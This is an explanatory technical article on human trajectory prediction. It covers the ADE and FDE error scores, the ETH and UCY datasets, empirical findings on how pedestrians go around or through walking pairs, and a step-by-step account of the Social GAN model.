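# Predicting how pedestrians move around groups, and what the ADE and FDE scores miss

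## The prediction task and its two standard scores

Human trajectory prediction means forecasting where people will walk over the next few seconds from where they have just been. The forecasts are mostly for machines that share space with pedestrians, such as delivery robots and self-driving cars. Safety agencies also use them to spot abnormal movement in crowds, and architects use them to plan evacuations (Finet, Da Silva Martins et al., 2025). That review, *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, counts 4,972 publications on the subject between 2020 and 2025.

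Early forecasting programs used rules that researchers wrote by hand. The best known, the social force model of 1995, treats each pedestrian as a particle attracted to its goal and repelled by obstacles and other people. Later programs learn from recordings of real pedestrians instead. In 2018 Gupta, Johnson and colleagues published *Social GAN*, which introduced a learned model and had the phrase "socially acceptable trajectories" in its subtitle. Researchers still use the phrase, but what it can mean depends on a model's inputs and outputs and on how they score the model.

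### The predictor and the planner

A robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.3 m/s close a gap of eleven metres in under five seconds. If the robot steers only by where the person is now, it will brake late or swerve into the space the person is about to enter. *Convolutional Neural Network for Trajectory Prediction* (Nikhil and Morris, 2018) gives the example of a food-delivery robot in a restaurant, which needs forecasts to avoid hitting people and to move smoothly.

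Two programs share this work. The predictor takes people's recent positions and outputs their likely future positions. The planner chooses the machine's own path, using the predictor's output. *NavThinker* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate around people, writes the planner's choice as a minimisation:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\star} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{a}} \left( c_{\text{task}}(\mathbf{a}) + \lambda\, c_{\text{social}}(\mathbf{a}, \boldsymbol{\xi}) \right)$$

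Here $\mathbf{a}$ is a sequence of robot actions (go forward, turn left, turn right, stop), and $c_{\text{task}}$ is low when the sequence brings the robot efficiently to its goal. The term $c_{\text{social}}$ is high when the sequence intrudes on people. To compute it, the planner needs $\boldsymbol{\xi}$, the future paths of everyone nearby, which a predictor supplies. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much delay the robot accepts to avoid intruding on people. The robot squeezes past a person in a corridor when $\lambda$ is small, but waits when it is large.

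In the simplest arrangement, which *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) calls decoupled, the predictor runs first and passes on a forecast that does not depend on what the robot does next. A coupled system treats people's paths as a function of the robot's choices. The standard prediction task is decoupled because it includes no robot.

### Eight positions in, twelve positions out

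The predictor receives the position of every person in the scene at 8 moments, 0.4 s apart, which gives it 3.2 s of history. It then outputs each person's position at the next 12 moments, which cover 4.8 s. A person walking at an ordinary pace travels about six metres in that time.

The position of person $i$ at step $t$ is $(x_i^t, y_i^t)$, in metres on the ground. A model receives steps 1 to 8 and predicts steps 9 to 20, so each person contributes 16 numbers to the input and 24 to the output. Social GAN uses only these input positions, with no map, camera image or information about where anyone wants to go. Other models add a person's velocity and heading, or a picture of the surroundings, but the time window has hardly changed since 2018. *Social Graph Mamba* (2026) still uses 8 input steps and 12 output steps.

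A few seconds of past movement rarely determine where a pedestrian will go next. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) describes a pedestrian who has just come off a crosswalk and may walk straight on down the pavement, turn left, or turn right to cross again. All of these are reasonable, and the past 3.2 s may look the same in each case. Other people add to the uncertainty. When two walkers approach head-on, both may step to their left or both to their right, or one may slow down and let the other go by.

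A model that must give one answer handles this badly. Suppose that a walker is equally likely to pass an oncoming person 0.5 m to the left or 0.5 m to the right, and that training penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome. A forecast of "left" is correct half the time and off by 1 m the other half, so its average penalty is 0.5 m². A forecast of the middle is always off by 0.5 m, a penalty of 0.25 m². Training therefore favours the middle path, although it runs straight into the other person and nobody will take it. Gupta and colleagues criticised earlier models for learning "average behavior" in this way, and the tendency persists in recent models that output a single path. In *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026), the forecasts closely follow people who walk straight, but when a person turns sharply, the predicted path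 curves more gently.

Most predictors therefore output many possible futures. They usually take random numbers as input along with the observed positions, so each new draw gives a different result. Each result, called a sample, contains a path for every person in the scene. The number of samples, $K$, is 20 by convention.

### The ETH and UCY recordings

To train and test such a model, researchers need recordings of real people with every position marked. Most use the same two collections, named after ETH Zurich and the University of Cyprus (UCY). Cameras filmed both outdoors from a raised viewpoint. The ETH collection, from 2009, has two sets, called ETH and Hotel. Hotel shows the area around a public transport stop, according to *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (2018). The UCY collection has three sets, called Univ, Zara1 and Zara2.

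The UCY data was originally collected to animate crowds, not to forecast movement. In *Crowds by example*, Lerner, Chrysanthou and Lischinski (2007) wanted to animate crowds without writing rules for them. They tracked pedestrians in video, and each simulated walker searched the tracks for a situation like its own and copied what the real person had done.

*Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (2023) lists 750 trajectories in the ETH collection and 786 in UCY, which add up to the 1,536 pedestrians that Gupta and colleagues report. Finet and colleagues list 2,206 for the same five sets, in 54.5 minutes of recording. The scenes contain couples and larger groups, people who cross paths, people idling by shop fronts, and groups that form and break up. None of the scenes is densely crowded. Finet and colleagues measured the highest average density in Univ, at one person per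 2.6 m², compared with one per nearly 7 m² in the ETH scene.

Researchers usually use a leave-one-out test. They train a model on four of the sets and test it on the fifth, repeat this until each set has been the test set once, and report the average of the five results. This tests whether a model can forecast in a place it has no data from. The test is weaker for the two Zara sets because they show the same street, so a model tested on one has trained on the other.

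*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), which studies how well a model's predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors, splits the data differently. It trains mainly on 70% of each collection and tests on the rest, so that training and testing conditions match. Scores from the two procedures are not comparable.

### ADE, FDE and the best of K

Both standard scores measure the distance between where the model put a person and where the person really went. Number the predicted steps from 1 to $T$, with $T = 12$, and let $\mathbf{y}_i^t$ be the actual position of person $i$ at step $t$ and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^t$ the predicted one. The average displacement error, ADE, is the mean distance over all predicted steps:

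$$\text{ADE}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^t - \mathbf{y}_i^t \right\rVert$$

The final displacement error, FDE, is the distance at the last step only:

$$\text{FDE}_i = \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^T - \mathbf{y}_i^T \right\rVert$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in $x$ and $y$. Weng and colleagues print the distances squared, but Finet and colleagues, like Nikhil and Morris, leave them unsquared. Only the unsquared form gives an error in metres. The score for a whole test set is the mean over all $N$ people in it.

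With $K$ samples there are $K$ predicted paths for each person and still only one actual path. The best-of-K score counts the closest path and ignores the others:

$$\text{ADE}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{k=1,\dots,K} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^{t,k} - \mathbf{y}_i^t \right\rVert$$

$$\text{FDE}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{k=1,\dots,K} \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_i^{T,k} - \mathbf{y}_i^T \right\rVert$$

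The minimum is inside the sum over people, so the closest path is chosen separately for each person. One walker's may come from sample 4 and a neighbour's from sample 17. *Social Graph Mamba* describes this as "oracle selection", a fair name because choosing the closest path requires knowing the actual one. Forecasts are scored this way because a recording shows only one outcome. If a model forecasts a left turn in some samples and a right turn in others, and the person goes left, the right turns were not necessarily mistakes.

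This example shows how the scores are calculated, using three predicted steps instead of twelve. A woman walking in the $x$ direction is last observed at (0, 0). She takes one more step straight ahead, then slows and drifts to her left. The model outputs three samples: in A she continues straight at the same speed, in B she moves left early, and in C she moves right.

| Step | Actual position | Sample A | Error of A | Sample B | Error of B | Sample C | Error of C |
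|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.0) | (0.6, 0.0) | 0.0 m | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.3 m | (0.6, −0.3) | 0.3 m |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.2) | (1.2, 0.0) | 0.2 m | (1.2, 0.5) | 0.3 m | (1.2, −0.4) | 0.6 m |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.4) | (1.8, 0.0) | 0.5 m | (1.5, 0.6) | 0.2 m | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.9 m |

At step 3, sample A is 0.3 m too far forward and 0.4 m too far to the right, so its error is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$ m. Its ADE is (0.0 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.23 m and its FDE is 0.5 m. Sample B has an ADE of 0.27 m and an FDE of 0.2 m, and sample C has 0.6 m and 0.9 m. The best-of-3 scores can come from different samples. Here the best ADE is 0.23 m, from sample A, and the best FDE is 0.2 m, from sample B. Finet and colleagues write plain ADE for a model with several outputs as the mean over all samples, which would be 0.37 m here, so any quoted error needs to be given with its $K$.

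The published errors below are all for 12 predicted steps, averaged over the five sets. Gupta and colleagues found an ADE of 0.79 m and an FDE of 1.59 m for a straight-line fit, compared with 0.58 m and 1.18 m for the most accurate version of Social GAN, using the best of 20 samples. In October 2026, *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* reported best-of-20 errors of 0.21 m and 0.31 m. The Bi-Mamba model for mobile robots reached 0.29 m and 0.51 m with a single forecast per person. In eight years, the best-of-20 FDE has fallen from more than a metre to less than the width of a person's shoulders.

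### Three meanings of "socially acceptable"

A predicted path's distance from the actual path doesn't measure its social acceptability. Gupta and colleagues use "social acceptability" in at least three ways within one paper, and later authors have tended to pick whichever meaning suits their model.

"Socially acceptable" often means free of collisions. Gupta and colleagues use it this way when they compare how two versions of their model predict the paths of people who meet: the paths are acceptable because nobody collides. *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2022), which builds on Social GAN, likewise ties the social rules of human motion to collision-free forecasts, and it adds a step that repairs unsafe ones. This meaning is the easiest to check because it requires only the predicted positions and a minimum distance.

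The phrase can also mean plausible for a human. Social GAN trains one network to produce paths and a second, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. Gupta and colleagues define socially accepted behaviour as behaviour that can fool the discriminator. A forecast is therefore acceptable if it resembles the recordings. If people in the recordings brush past each other in a doorway, the forecast may show the same.

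The last meaning is the everyday one, in keeping with social norms. Gupta and colleagues mention yielding the right of way and respecting personal space, and concede that formalising such norms "is not trivial". Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, go further for robots. They separate safety (which includes not hitting anyone), comfort (which includes keeping a suitable distance and moving naturally) and compliance with norms (such as the local habit of passing on the left or right). They put the limit of personal distance at 1.2 m, but they call the study of such distances controversial and allow a robot to come closer where a corridor is too narrow to avoid it. Some norms cannot be determined from distances at all. For example, they point out that whether it is polite to pass between two people depends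 on whether the two are in conversation.

A path can be safe without being both plausible and polite. Two friends are walking 1.6 m apart, talking, when a man in a hurry walks between them. He stays 0.8 m from each, so he doesn't collide with them, and the path is plausible because people in a hurry do this. Most people would still consider it rude. A forecast in which he stops ten metres away and waits for the friends to pass is safe and extremely polite, but implausible because hardly anyone walks like that.

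It also matters whether the adjective applies to a predictor or a planner. Francis and colleagues wrote their principles for the robot's own conduct, where norms are rules to obey. A predictor must forecast what people will do, whether or not it is polite. If the man is about to cut between the two friends, the correct forecast shows him doing it. A planner given a forecast that he will go around them might send the robot through the gap he is about to use.

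## Stating what people do around groups

A man in a hurry will usually go around two friends who are talking, but he is more likely to walk between them if they are walking side by side in silence. A predictor has to forecast both behaviors, each about as often as it happens. To check whether it does, we first have to describe what people do.

A group is people who intentionally walk together, and a group of two is a pair. Group avoidance means that other people steer around a group as a unit, and that the group stays together while it avoids others. Passing between a group's members is an intrusion.

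### How many people walk in groups

In *The Walking Behaviour of Pedestrian Social Groups*, Moussaïd, Perozo and colleagues (2010) tracked 4,559 pedestrians on video, some in a public place in Toulouse on a weekday afternoon and the rest on a crowded shopping street on a Saturday. Two thirds were in groups (55% in Toulouse, 70% on the shopping street). Larger groups walked more slowly. A line fitted to the shopping-street data gives 1.16 m/s for a person alone and 0.92 m/s for a group of four.

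The share of pedestrians who walk in groups varies with the place and the time of day. Zanlungo, Yücel and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic group behaviour*, cite counts of up to 85%. They also cite a report that about 48% of the people who evacuated Sendai on foot during the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan did so in groups. A predictor that treats everyone as an independent walker is therefore often wrong about half or more of the people in the scene.

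### How researchers identify groups

Researchers usually identify groups by watching the video. Moussaïd's team looked for talking, laughter, smiles and gestures, which misses people who are together but silent. In *Intrinsic group behaviour II*, Zanlungo, Yücel and Kanda (2019) therefore separate a social group, whose members walk together on purpose, from a socially interacting group, whose members are also engaged with each other at that moment. Their coder noted whether people talked, touched, exchanged glances or looked in the same direction. When a group was silent, the coder had to guess from other clues, such as an adult walking with a child.

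Coders agree much more on who is in a group than on how intensely its members interact. In *Ecological Data Reveal Imbalances in Collision Avoidance Due to Groups' Social Interaction* (2024), Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues had two people label the same recordings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the coders reached 0.96 for group membership and 0.67 for intensity of interaction, though the two figures come from slightly different statistics. Zanlungo's team also suspected in 2017 that, when labelling social relations, coders tend to label a man and a woman as a couple if they walk side by side and as family if they don't. If so, part of the finding that couples walk side by side comes from the labelling.

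Watching video is too slow for millions of people, and many recordings contain no images at all. van der Laan and Corbetta (2026), in *Probabilistic dynamics of small groups in crowd flows*, had only positions. Overhead sensors recorded these ten times a second on a platform at Eindhoven Central Station between March 2021 and March 2024, for about 21 million trajectories. They found pairs in three steps:

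1. Link two people if both walk faster than 0.4 m/s for more than 1.5 s while they are in view together, and if their average distance during that time is under 1.5 m.
2. Keep only those who have a link to each other and to nobody else. Longer chains are larger groups.
3. Discard any pair that is in view together for less than 8 s or walking for less than 4 s.

This gave them about 6 million pairs. They checked the method by replaying hundreds of randomly chosen detections and by varying the thresholds, but they had no record of who had come to the station together. Two strangers who leave the same train and walk at the same speed towards the same exit could count as a pair.

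A whole standard test case also lasts eight seconds. A researcher with the full recording can use this method to label groups, but a predictor receives only the first 3.2 s of the test case.

### Side by side, in a V, or in single file

Group members walk side by side when there is room. In Toulouse, at an average of 0.03 people per square metre, Moussaïd's team found that groups of two, three and four all walked in a line across the direction of walking, with about 0.8 to 0.9 m between neighbours. On the shopping street, at 0.25 people per square metre, pairs stayed side by side but walked closer together, 0.54 m apart. In groups of three, the middle person dropped back and the outer two moved closer together, forming a V that opens towards the front. Groups of four formed a U in the same way.

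A V that opens forwards is a poor shape for getting through oncoming people, but Moussaïd and colleagues think that people walk this way so that they can see each other and talk. In their simulation, each walker adjusts position to avoid turning the head too far to see the others. With this rule, the simulated groups formed the observed V and slowed by 17% on average. Without it, they formed a wedge that points forwards. The 2019 study by Zanlungo and colleagues supports the explanation with real groups: groups of three who were not interacting did not keep the V and walked closer to single file.

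In the Eindhoven data, pairs go into single file when the crowd around them gets dense enough. Van der Laan and Corbetta measured density by counting everyone within 2 m of a pair, including the pair. With nobody else in that circle, pairs were at least 1.6 times as likely to walk side by side as in single file at every walking speed up to 1.75 m/s, and almost four times as likely at 1.35 m/s. When a pair walked through a standing crowd, single file became more likely than side by side above about 0.35 people per square metre, or the pair plus two or three others in the circle. At about one person per square metre, single file was up to ten times as likely. An oncoming crowd had nearly the same effect.

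A crowd moving the same way had a much weaker effect. Pairs whom the crowd was overtaking mostly stayed side by side until the density approached one person per square metre. A pair's formation therefore depends on which way its neighbours are walking as well as on density, and a predictor needs to account for both. These figures come from one long, narrow platform, and van der Laan and Corbetta left out crowds that cross a pair's path from the side.

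The distance between the members of a pair also depends on their formation. As density rose, the most common distance fell from 0.7 m to 0.6 m for pairs walking side by side, and from 1.3 m to 0.95 m for pairs in single file. A rule that counts a pair as split up once its members are more than a metre apart would therefore be wrong for many pairs in single file.

The most crowded of the standard ETH and UCY sets averages only 0.38 people per square metre. This suggests that pairs rarely walk in single file in most of the data researchers use to test predictors, although the density around a pair can differ from the scene's average.

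The relation between two people also affects how they walk. Zanlungo's team measured this in 2017 in a shopping and office complex in Osaka, splitting the distance between the two into a sideways part and a front-to-back part. These are the averages:

| Relation | Pairs | Distance apart | Sideways | Front to back | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couples | 96 | 0.71 m | 0.60 m | 0.29 m | 1.10 m/s |
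| Friends | 318 | 0.79 m | 0.66 m | 0.31 m | 1.14 m/s |
| Colleagues | 358 | 0.85 m | 0.72 m | 0.33 m | 1.27 m/s |
| Families | 246 | 0.86 m | 0.58 m | 0.50 m | 1.09 m/s |

Families are the least orderly, partly because children speed up suddenly and wander.

### Going around a pair or through it

Most older pedestrian models assume that a walker who meets two people responds to each separately, and they add the two responses. In these models, two strangers who happen to be side by side have the same effect as a couple in conversation, if both pairs are the same distance apart. In *Social aspects of collision avoidance*, Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues (2023) tested whether real people behave this way when a lone walker and a pair meet head-on.

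They used two sets of recordings from Osaka. In the first, from the same complex, coders had labelled 816 pairs by relation: 314 as colleagues, 253 as friends, 180 as family and 69 as couples. In the second, from an underground pedestrian street, coders had labelled 859 pairs by how strongly the two people were interacting, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (strongly): 140 at level 0, 159 at level 1, 460 at level 2 and 100 at level 3. The coders received no definition of the levels, but first watched three hours of video to get a feeling for the range.

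For each encounter Gregorj and colleagues compared two distances, both from the lone walker to the midpoint of the pair. The first is how close the walker would have come by going straight on. They took the walker's position $\mathbf{r}$ and velocity $\mathbf{v}$ relative to the pair on entering a square that extends 4 m from the midpoint in each direction, and extended that course as a straight line. Its closest distance to the midpoint is

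$$r_b = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{v} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

The second distance, $r_0$, is how close the walker actually came. If $r_0$ is larger than $r_b$, someone made room. Both distances are then divided by the average gap between the members of that kind of pair. Each member is half a gap from the midpoint, so a straight-line distance below 0.5 means the walker was heading between them.

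Suppose two friends are 0.8 m apart and a man 4 m in front of them is walking straight towards them, 0.2 m to one side of their midpoint. His straight-line distance is 0.2 m, or 0.25 gaps, so he is on course to pass between them. If he goes around them and passes 1.2 m from the midpoint, his actual distance is 1.5 gaps. If he walks through without changing course, his actual distance is the same as his straight-line distance, 0.25 gaps.

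When the straight line led between the members, walkers stayed much farther from couples and friends than from colleagues and families. They also made room for pairs at interaction levels 1 to 3. For pairs at level 0, the actual distance was about equal to the straight-line distance throughout, so on average neither side avoided the other. These differences were statistically significant when the straight line passed within 1.5 gaps of the midpoint and disappeared beyond 2 gaps, where nobody needed to move.

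Intrusions followed the same pattern. Walkers were more likely to intrude on colleagues, families and pairs who interacted little or not at all than on couples, friends and strongly interacting pairs. Gregorj and colleagues counted an intrusion whenever the walker came within one full gap of the midpoint. This loose definition includes people who brushed past on the outside.

To summarise the strength of avoidance in one number, they borrowed a formula from the physics of colliding particles:

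$$U' = \frac{r_0^2 - r_b^2}{r_0^2}$$

It is 0 when the walker passes where the straight line led, and it approaches 1 when a walker on a collision course ends up far away. For the man who goes around the two friends, it is $1 - (0.2/1.2)^2 = 0.97$. When calculated from average distances in metres, it rose more steeply at close range for couples and strongly interacting pairs than for two lone walkers, and less steeply for colleagues, families and weakly interacting pairs. A sum of two identical responses can't produce both results.

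Gregorj and colleagues are cautious about why people go around couples. People may do so out of politeness, but couples also leave less space between them. If a body is about 0.45 m wide, the sideways distances in the table leave about 0.15 m between the average couple and 0.27 m between average colleagues. A third person can't walk through either gap unless the pair moves apart, and colleagues have less far to move. A different explanation applies to families, because most of these pairs were a parent and a child who often didn't walk side by side, so there was less of a formation to respect. The study also took its data on relation and interaction from different places, so it can't show whether people avoid couples because they are couples or because they are talking.

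### What this means for a predictor

Pedestrians tend to avoid walking through groups, but how strongly depends on the group. A model is wrong if it predicts that people always walk through groups or that they never do. The second error is easier to miss because the predicted pedestrians look polite. In the Osaka recordings, a walker heading for the middle of a pair who were ignoring each other typically kept going.

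A model can express this with 20 samples. If a quarter of walkers go through a certain kind of pair, about five of the samples should show that. But positions don't directly show whether two people are talking or how they are related. Some of this may be recoverable, since Zanlungo and colleagues report inferring the relation from trajectories in earlier work. However, the average sideways distances for couples and colleagues differ by only 0.12 m, and the standard deviation within each kind of pair is about 0.15 m. A few seconds of spacing will rarely show which kind of pair it is, so a good forecast should often include both outcomes.

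Some newer recordings supply the missing information. *The Group Interaction Field for Learning and Explaining Pedestrian Anticipation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses videos labelled by relation (acquaintances or family) and by interaction (none, non-physical such as talking, or physical such as holding hands). Its model is given the interaction labels and the direction each person was looking, which a machine in the street would have to work out from its own cameras.

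### Who gives way

The distance between a walker and a pair doesn't show which of them changed course. Gregorj and colleagues (2024) measured the walker and the pair separately in 609 head-on encounters on the underground street. They took each person's direction over the first half second, extended it as a straight line, and used 15 measures of how far the person strayed from that line.

Nobody walks perfectly straight, so the baseline is how far people stray over 4 m stretches with no other pedestrians nearby. Lone walkers strayed by 8.4 cm on average, pairs who were not interacting by 6.7 cm and strongly interacting pairs by 12.2 cm. Walking with someone seems to steady a person's path unless the two are interacting strongly, which seems to make it less straight.

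When a lone walker met a pair, the lone walker deviated more from their course on all 15 measures. Pairs who were not interacting deviated over 1.5 times as much as they did undisturbed on most measures, while interacting pairs hardly changed course. The lone walker therefore does most of the avoiding, and nearly all of it when the pair is interacting.

Gregorj and colleagues also suggest that lone walkers notice when a pair is absorbed in conversation and swerve more to compensate. The evidence for this is weaker. Walkers tended to swerve more for strongly interacting pairs, but on most measures the difference was not statistically significant, and only 45 of the encounters involved a pair at level 0. The researchers concede that a simple sum of two responses might explain why the lone walker moves more than the pair.

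There is no such clear rule when two lone walkers meet. The Psychologist describes experiments by Alexander Knorr's team in which roughly a quarter of participants tended to give way, a quarter usually went first and the rest did some of each. Height, weight, age, gender and personality made no difference.

### Which side people pass on

When two people meet head-on, they have to choose a side to pass on, and the usual choice varies between countries. Measurements in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model* show Japanese pedestrians keeping to the left of corridors and overtaking on the right. According to *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010), people in continental Europe more often keep right. Crowds in London do too, although cars there drive on the left. *Comparative study of multidirectional pedestrian flows* found no significant preference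 for the right among participants in Pakistan.

The side people drive on has at most a small influence. In *An investigation of left/right driving rules on deviations while walking* (2017), Thomas, Churches and colleagues asked 34 Swiss and 36 Australian participants to walk through the middle of a doorway. The Swiss, who drive on the right, drifted right, and the Australians showed no significant drift. But nobody was coming the other way, so this is only indirect evidence about passing.

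*Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) offers a better explanation, which is that the preference is a convention. Two people get past each other more easily if both favour the same side, so a small initial majority grows, and the favoured side can be the left in one region and the right in another. An experiment by Xiao, Gao and colleagues in *Go left or right?* (2019) fits this account. Participants started around a circle and walked to the opposite point. About 70% went to the right, and they moved more efficiently than the others. Handedness, gender and height had no significant effect.

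Groups complicate the pattern because lone walkers in the Osaka complex passed couples on the right and friends on the left more often than average. Gregorj and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. The local convention still matters for any predictor used in a new country. One trained only on the recordings from Zurich and Cyprus has had no examples of how people pass each other in Osaka.

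### Checks on a forecast

All of this behaviour leaves traces in people's positions, so the same measurements work on recorded paths and on predicted ones.

| Question | What to measure | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the group stay together? | Distance between members at each step, and whether they are side by side or in single file | Pairs keep about 0.6–0.7 m side by side and 0.95–1.3 m in single file, and may open briefly to let someone through |
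| Does the other person go around or through? | Whether the person's path crosses the line between two members | Mostly around couples, friends and people in conversation; more often through colleagues, families and silent pairs |
| At what distance? | Closest actual distance to the group's midpoint, compared with the straight-line distance | The actual distance is larger on a collision course, except with pairs who are not interacting |
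| Who gives way? | How far each side strays from its initial course, compared with its usual wandering | The lone walker moves more, and an interacting pair hardly moves |
| On which side do they pass? | Share of head-on meetings that pass on the left and on the right | Depends on the country |

The first four checks only work if someone has marked the groups in the recording. They are more useful over many encounters than over one, because a single instance of a pedestrian walking between two friends is neither right nor wrong by itself. The predicted share of such walks should match the recorded share for the same kind of group. Turning the checks into scores for a model requires further choices, which are covered later.

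The 0.4 s between time steps can also hide an intrusion. If a man and a pair walk towards each other, both at 1.2 m/s, they get almost a metre closer with every time step. If he passes 0.2 m from the pair's midpoint halfway between two time steps, he is 0.52 m away at both, which looks like a pass on the outside. Gregorj and colleagues estimated positions between the recorded ones to avoid this error, even though their recorded positions were much less than the standard 0.4 s apart.

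## Training an adversarial predictor: Social GAN step by step

Social GAN grew out of two earlier models of how pedestrians move. *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) used rules written by hand. *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) replaced the rules with a neural network that learned from recordings, but it made only one forecast for each person, and such a model tends to predict an average path that nobody would walk. In 2018 Gupta and colleagues tried to solve this with Social GAN, which trains two networks against each other. Newer models are far more accurate, and Social GAN now matters mainly because later researchers built on its parts and also claimed to produce socially acceptable forecasts.

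### From social forces to Social LSTM

The social force model treats a person's motivation to change speed or direction as if it were a physical force. The total force on person $i$ is a sum:

$$\mathbf{F}_i = \frac{v_i^0\,\mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{v}_i}{\tau} + \sum_j \mathbf{f}_{ij} + \sum_B \mathbf{f}_{iB} + \sum_a \mathbf{f}_{ia}$$

In the first term, $v_i^0$ is the person's preferred walking speed, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the direction of the goal and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the current velocity. This term brings people back to their preferred speed and direction over a time $\tau$, which Helbing and Molnár set to 0.5 s. The other terms are repulsion from every other person $j$ and every wall or obstacle $B$, and attraction to things such as friends, street artists and shop windows. With the values they chose, someone standing 1 m away causes an acceleration of 0.25 m/s², and someone standing 0.5 m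 away causes 1.3 m/s².

Helbing and Molnár thought that the attraction term explains why groups form, and they compared groups to molecules, but they left attraction out of their simulations for simplicity. The simulated pedestrians formed lanes and took turns at a narrow door, but the simulations didn't include friends walking together. The model also adds up the forces from different people, an assumption that the recordings from Osaka later contradicted.

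Alahi and colleagues gave each person in the scene a copy of the same long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary in a list of numbers called the hidden state. On its own, each copy has no information about anyone else, so Alahi and colleagues added pooling, a step that combines information about the other people into one vector for each person. They placed a grid around the person, added up the hidden states of the neighbours in each cell, and fed the result into the person's LSTM at the next time step.

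Alahi's team reported an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.27 for Social LSTM with pooling, compared with 0.44 without it and 0.39 for a social force model that included a term for groups. A simpler version that pooled only the neighbours' positions reached 0.28, so nearly all of the gain came from knowing where the neighbours were. Gupta and colleagues could not reproduce the improvement, getting an ADE of 0.72 m for Social LSTM and 0.70 m for a plain LSTM. They note that Alahi's team had also trained on synthetic data, which Gupta's team did not use.

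Alahi and colleagues also reported, based on a set of pictures, that their model predicts the paths of couples and groups jointly, although nothing in the model marks who belongs to a group.

Training that minimises squared distance favours the average path, as in the earlier example of the walker who may pass an oncoming person 0.5 m to the left or right. Social LSTM has the same weakness, although it doesn't use squared distance. It predicts a bell curve over the next position, and training maximises the probability of the actual position under that curve. Because a bell curve has only one peak, the best fit for this walker is centred between the two paths, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The position it predicts as most likely is therefore one that the walker never takes.

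### Encoding one person's past

The part of Social GAN that produces paths is the generator. It starts with an encoder, which handles each person separately. At each observed step a small network $\phi$ turns the person's two coordinates into 16 numbers, and an LSTM uses them to update its hidden state:

$$e_i^t = \phi(x_i^t, y_i^t), \qquad h_i^t = \text{LSTM}(h_i^{t-1}, e_i^t)$$

After the eighth step, $h_i^8$ is a list of 16 numbers that summarises the person's last 3.2 s. The encoder uses the same weights, the numbers adjusted during training, for every pedestrian, so what it learns from one applies to all. Gupta and colleagues use relative coordinates, so the same walk gives the same summary anywhere on the street.

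From each person's own track, the model can learn how speed and heading carry over into the next few seconds, and what a person who has begun to turn or slow down tends to do next. It can't learn who is walking together, because two friends walking side by side at the same speed have almost identical hidden states, and so do two strangers walking at that speed on opposite sides of the street.

### Pooling the people around them

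Information about other people enters in the pooling step. For person $i$, the model goes through everyone else in the scene. It takes each other person's position relative to $i$, together with that person's hidden state, and passes both through a small network (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron):

$$q_{ij} = \text{MLP}\left(x_j - x_i,\; y_j - y_i,\; h_j\right)$$

This gives one list of numbers for each neighbour. The pooled vector $P_i$ keeps the largest value in each place of the list, an operation known as an element-wise maximum:

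$$P_i = \max_{j \neq i}\, q_{ij}$$

Suppose three neighbours have the lists (0.1, 0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.8). The pooled vector takes the largest number in each place, giving (0.7, 0.9, 0.8), with one number from each neighbour. Training determines what the places stand for. One might be high when somebody nearby is walking towards $i$, and another when somebody is less than a metre away.

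A maximum works for any number of people, and their order doesn't affect the result. It also has no distance limit, whereas Social LSTM's grid leaves out everyone beyond its edge. The model could use $P_i$ to learn that people step aside when somebody is coming towards them, or that they keep pace with somebody who stays close by.

Learning to avoid a group as a unit is harder. The small network processes each neighbour separately, so it never compares one with another. When a man walks towards a couple, his pooled vector can encode that people are approaching. The later layers would have to infer from the maxima that the two are walking together, but max pooling has discarded much of the information they would need. If both members of the couple produce a high value at the same position in the vector, only the higher one remains, so two oncoming people can give the same number as one.

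Social GAN pools once, after the last observed step, while Social LSTM pools at every step. This makes Social GAN much faster. On the same graphics processor, a 12-step forecast took 0.15 s with Social GAN and 2.61 s with Social LSTM. Without any pooling, Social GAN took 0.05 s.

The drawback of pooling once is that the predicted people can't react to each other's predicted movements. Each path continues for 4.8 s from a single snapshot of where everyone was and how they were moving. However, the paper's decoder equations include pooling at every time step, while its text and its explanation of the model's speed describe pooling once.

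### Adding noise and producing a path

The decoder turns all of this into positions. It is another LSTM, with a hidden state of 32 numbers, and its starting state combines the person's own past, the pooled vector and a list of random numbers $z$:

$$c_i = \gamma(P_i, h_i^8), \qquad d_i = [c_i, z], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $\gamma$ is another small network, and the square brackets join the two lists end to end. The decoder outputs the first predicted position, takes that position as its next input, outputs the second, and continues to the twelfth. A new draw of $z$ gives a new sample.

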